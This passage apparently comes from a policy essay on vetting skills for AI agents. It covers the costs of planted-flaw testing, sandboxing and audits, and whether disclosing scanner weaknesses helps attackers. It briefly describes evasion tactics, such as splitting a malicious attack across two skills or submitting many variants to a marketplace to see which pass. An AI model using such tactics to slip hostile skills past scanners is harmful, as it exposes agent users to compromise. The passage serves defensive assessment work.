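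Some of the most useful measures are also cheap. Restricting a login to one customer's records may take a developer a day, and it protects against attacks that an expensive test might miss. Planting flaws costs more, since making and checking 50 of them would cost $2,500 at half an hour per flaw and $100 an hour. But a marketplace or scanner maker could do this once per scanner version and publish the results for all its users.

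Running every skill in a sandbox is harder to afford. Koc and colleagues think it gives the most accurate signal but is difficult to do for a whole marketplace. At five minutes per skill, running the 67,453 skills in their data would take one machine about 234 days, or a hundred machines less than two and a half days. The model would be an additional cost. A marketplace with less money could run only new skills, popular ones and those that request dangerous permissions.

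The objection about cost is stronger against expert testing and outside audits, which remain expensive each time. A company that can't pay for them can still limit what the agent is allowed to do until the evidence it has is sufficient. For example, if it can't show that the agent handles refunds safely, it can leave refunds to an employee.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Publishing a scanner's weaknesses could help attackers evade it. Someone who reads that ExampleScan found none of the ten flaws that required two skills would know to split an attack between two skills.

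Even when a scanner's detection rates are secret, attackers can often find out what it misses by submitting fifty variations of a skill to a marketplace and seeing which ones pass. A manager choosing a skill is unlikely to do that. Secrecy therefore keeps buyers ignorant while delaying determined attackers only a little.

The objection is stronger for details an attacker could use directly. An issuer should keep the planted flaws secret so that it can reuse them, and should withhold the location of an unfixed flaw until the owner has had time to fix it. It can still publish the number of planted flaws, the broad classes and the detection rates. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for audits, with a summary or an edited report for the public and the full report for the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

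For a private scanner that outsiders can't test, even publishing the rates by class may substantially help attackers. In that case, the issuer could show those rates only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, and publish the overall rate and the exclusions. If the issuer considers even the overall rate too sensitive to publish, it should at least not call the skill "safe".
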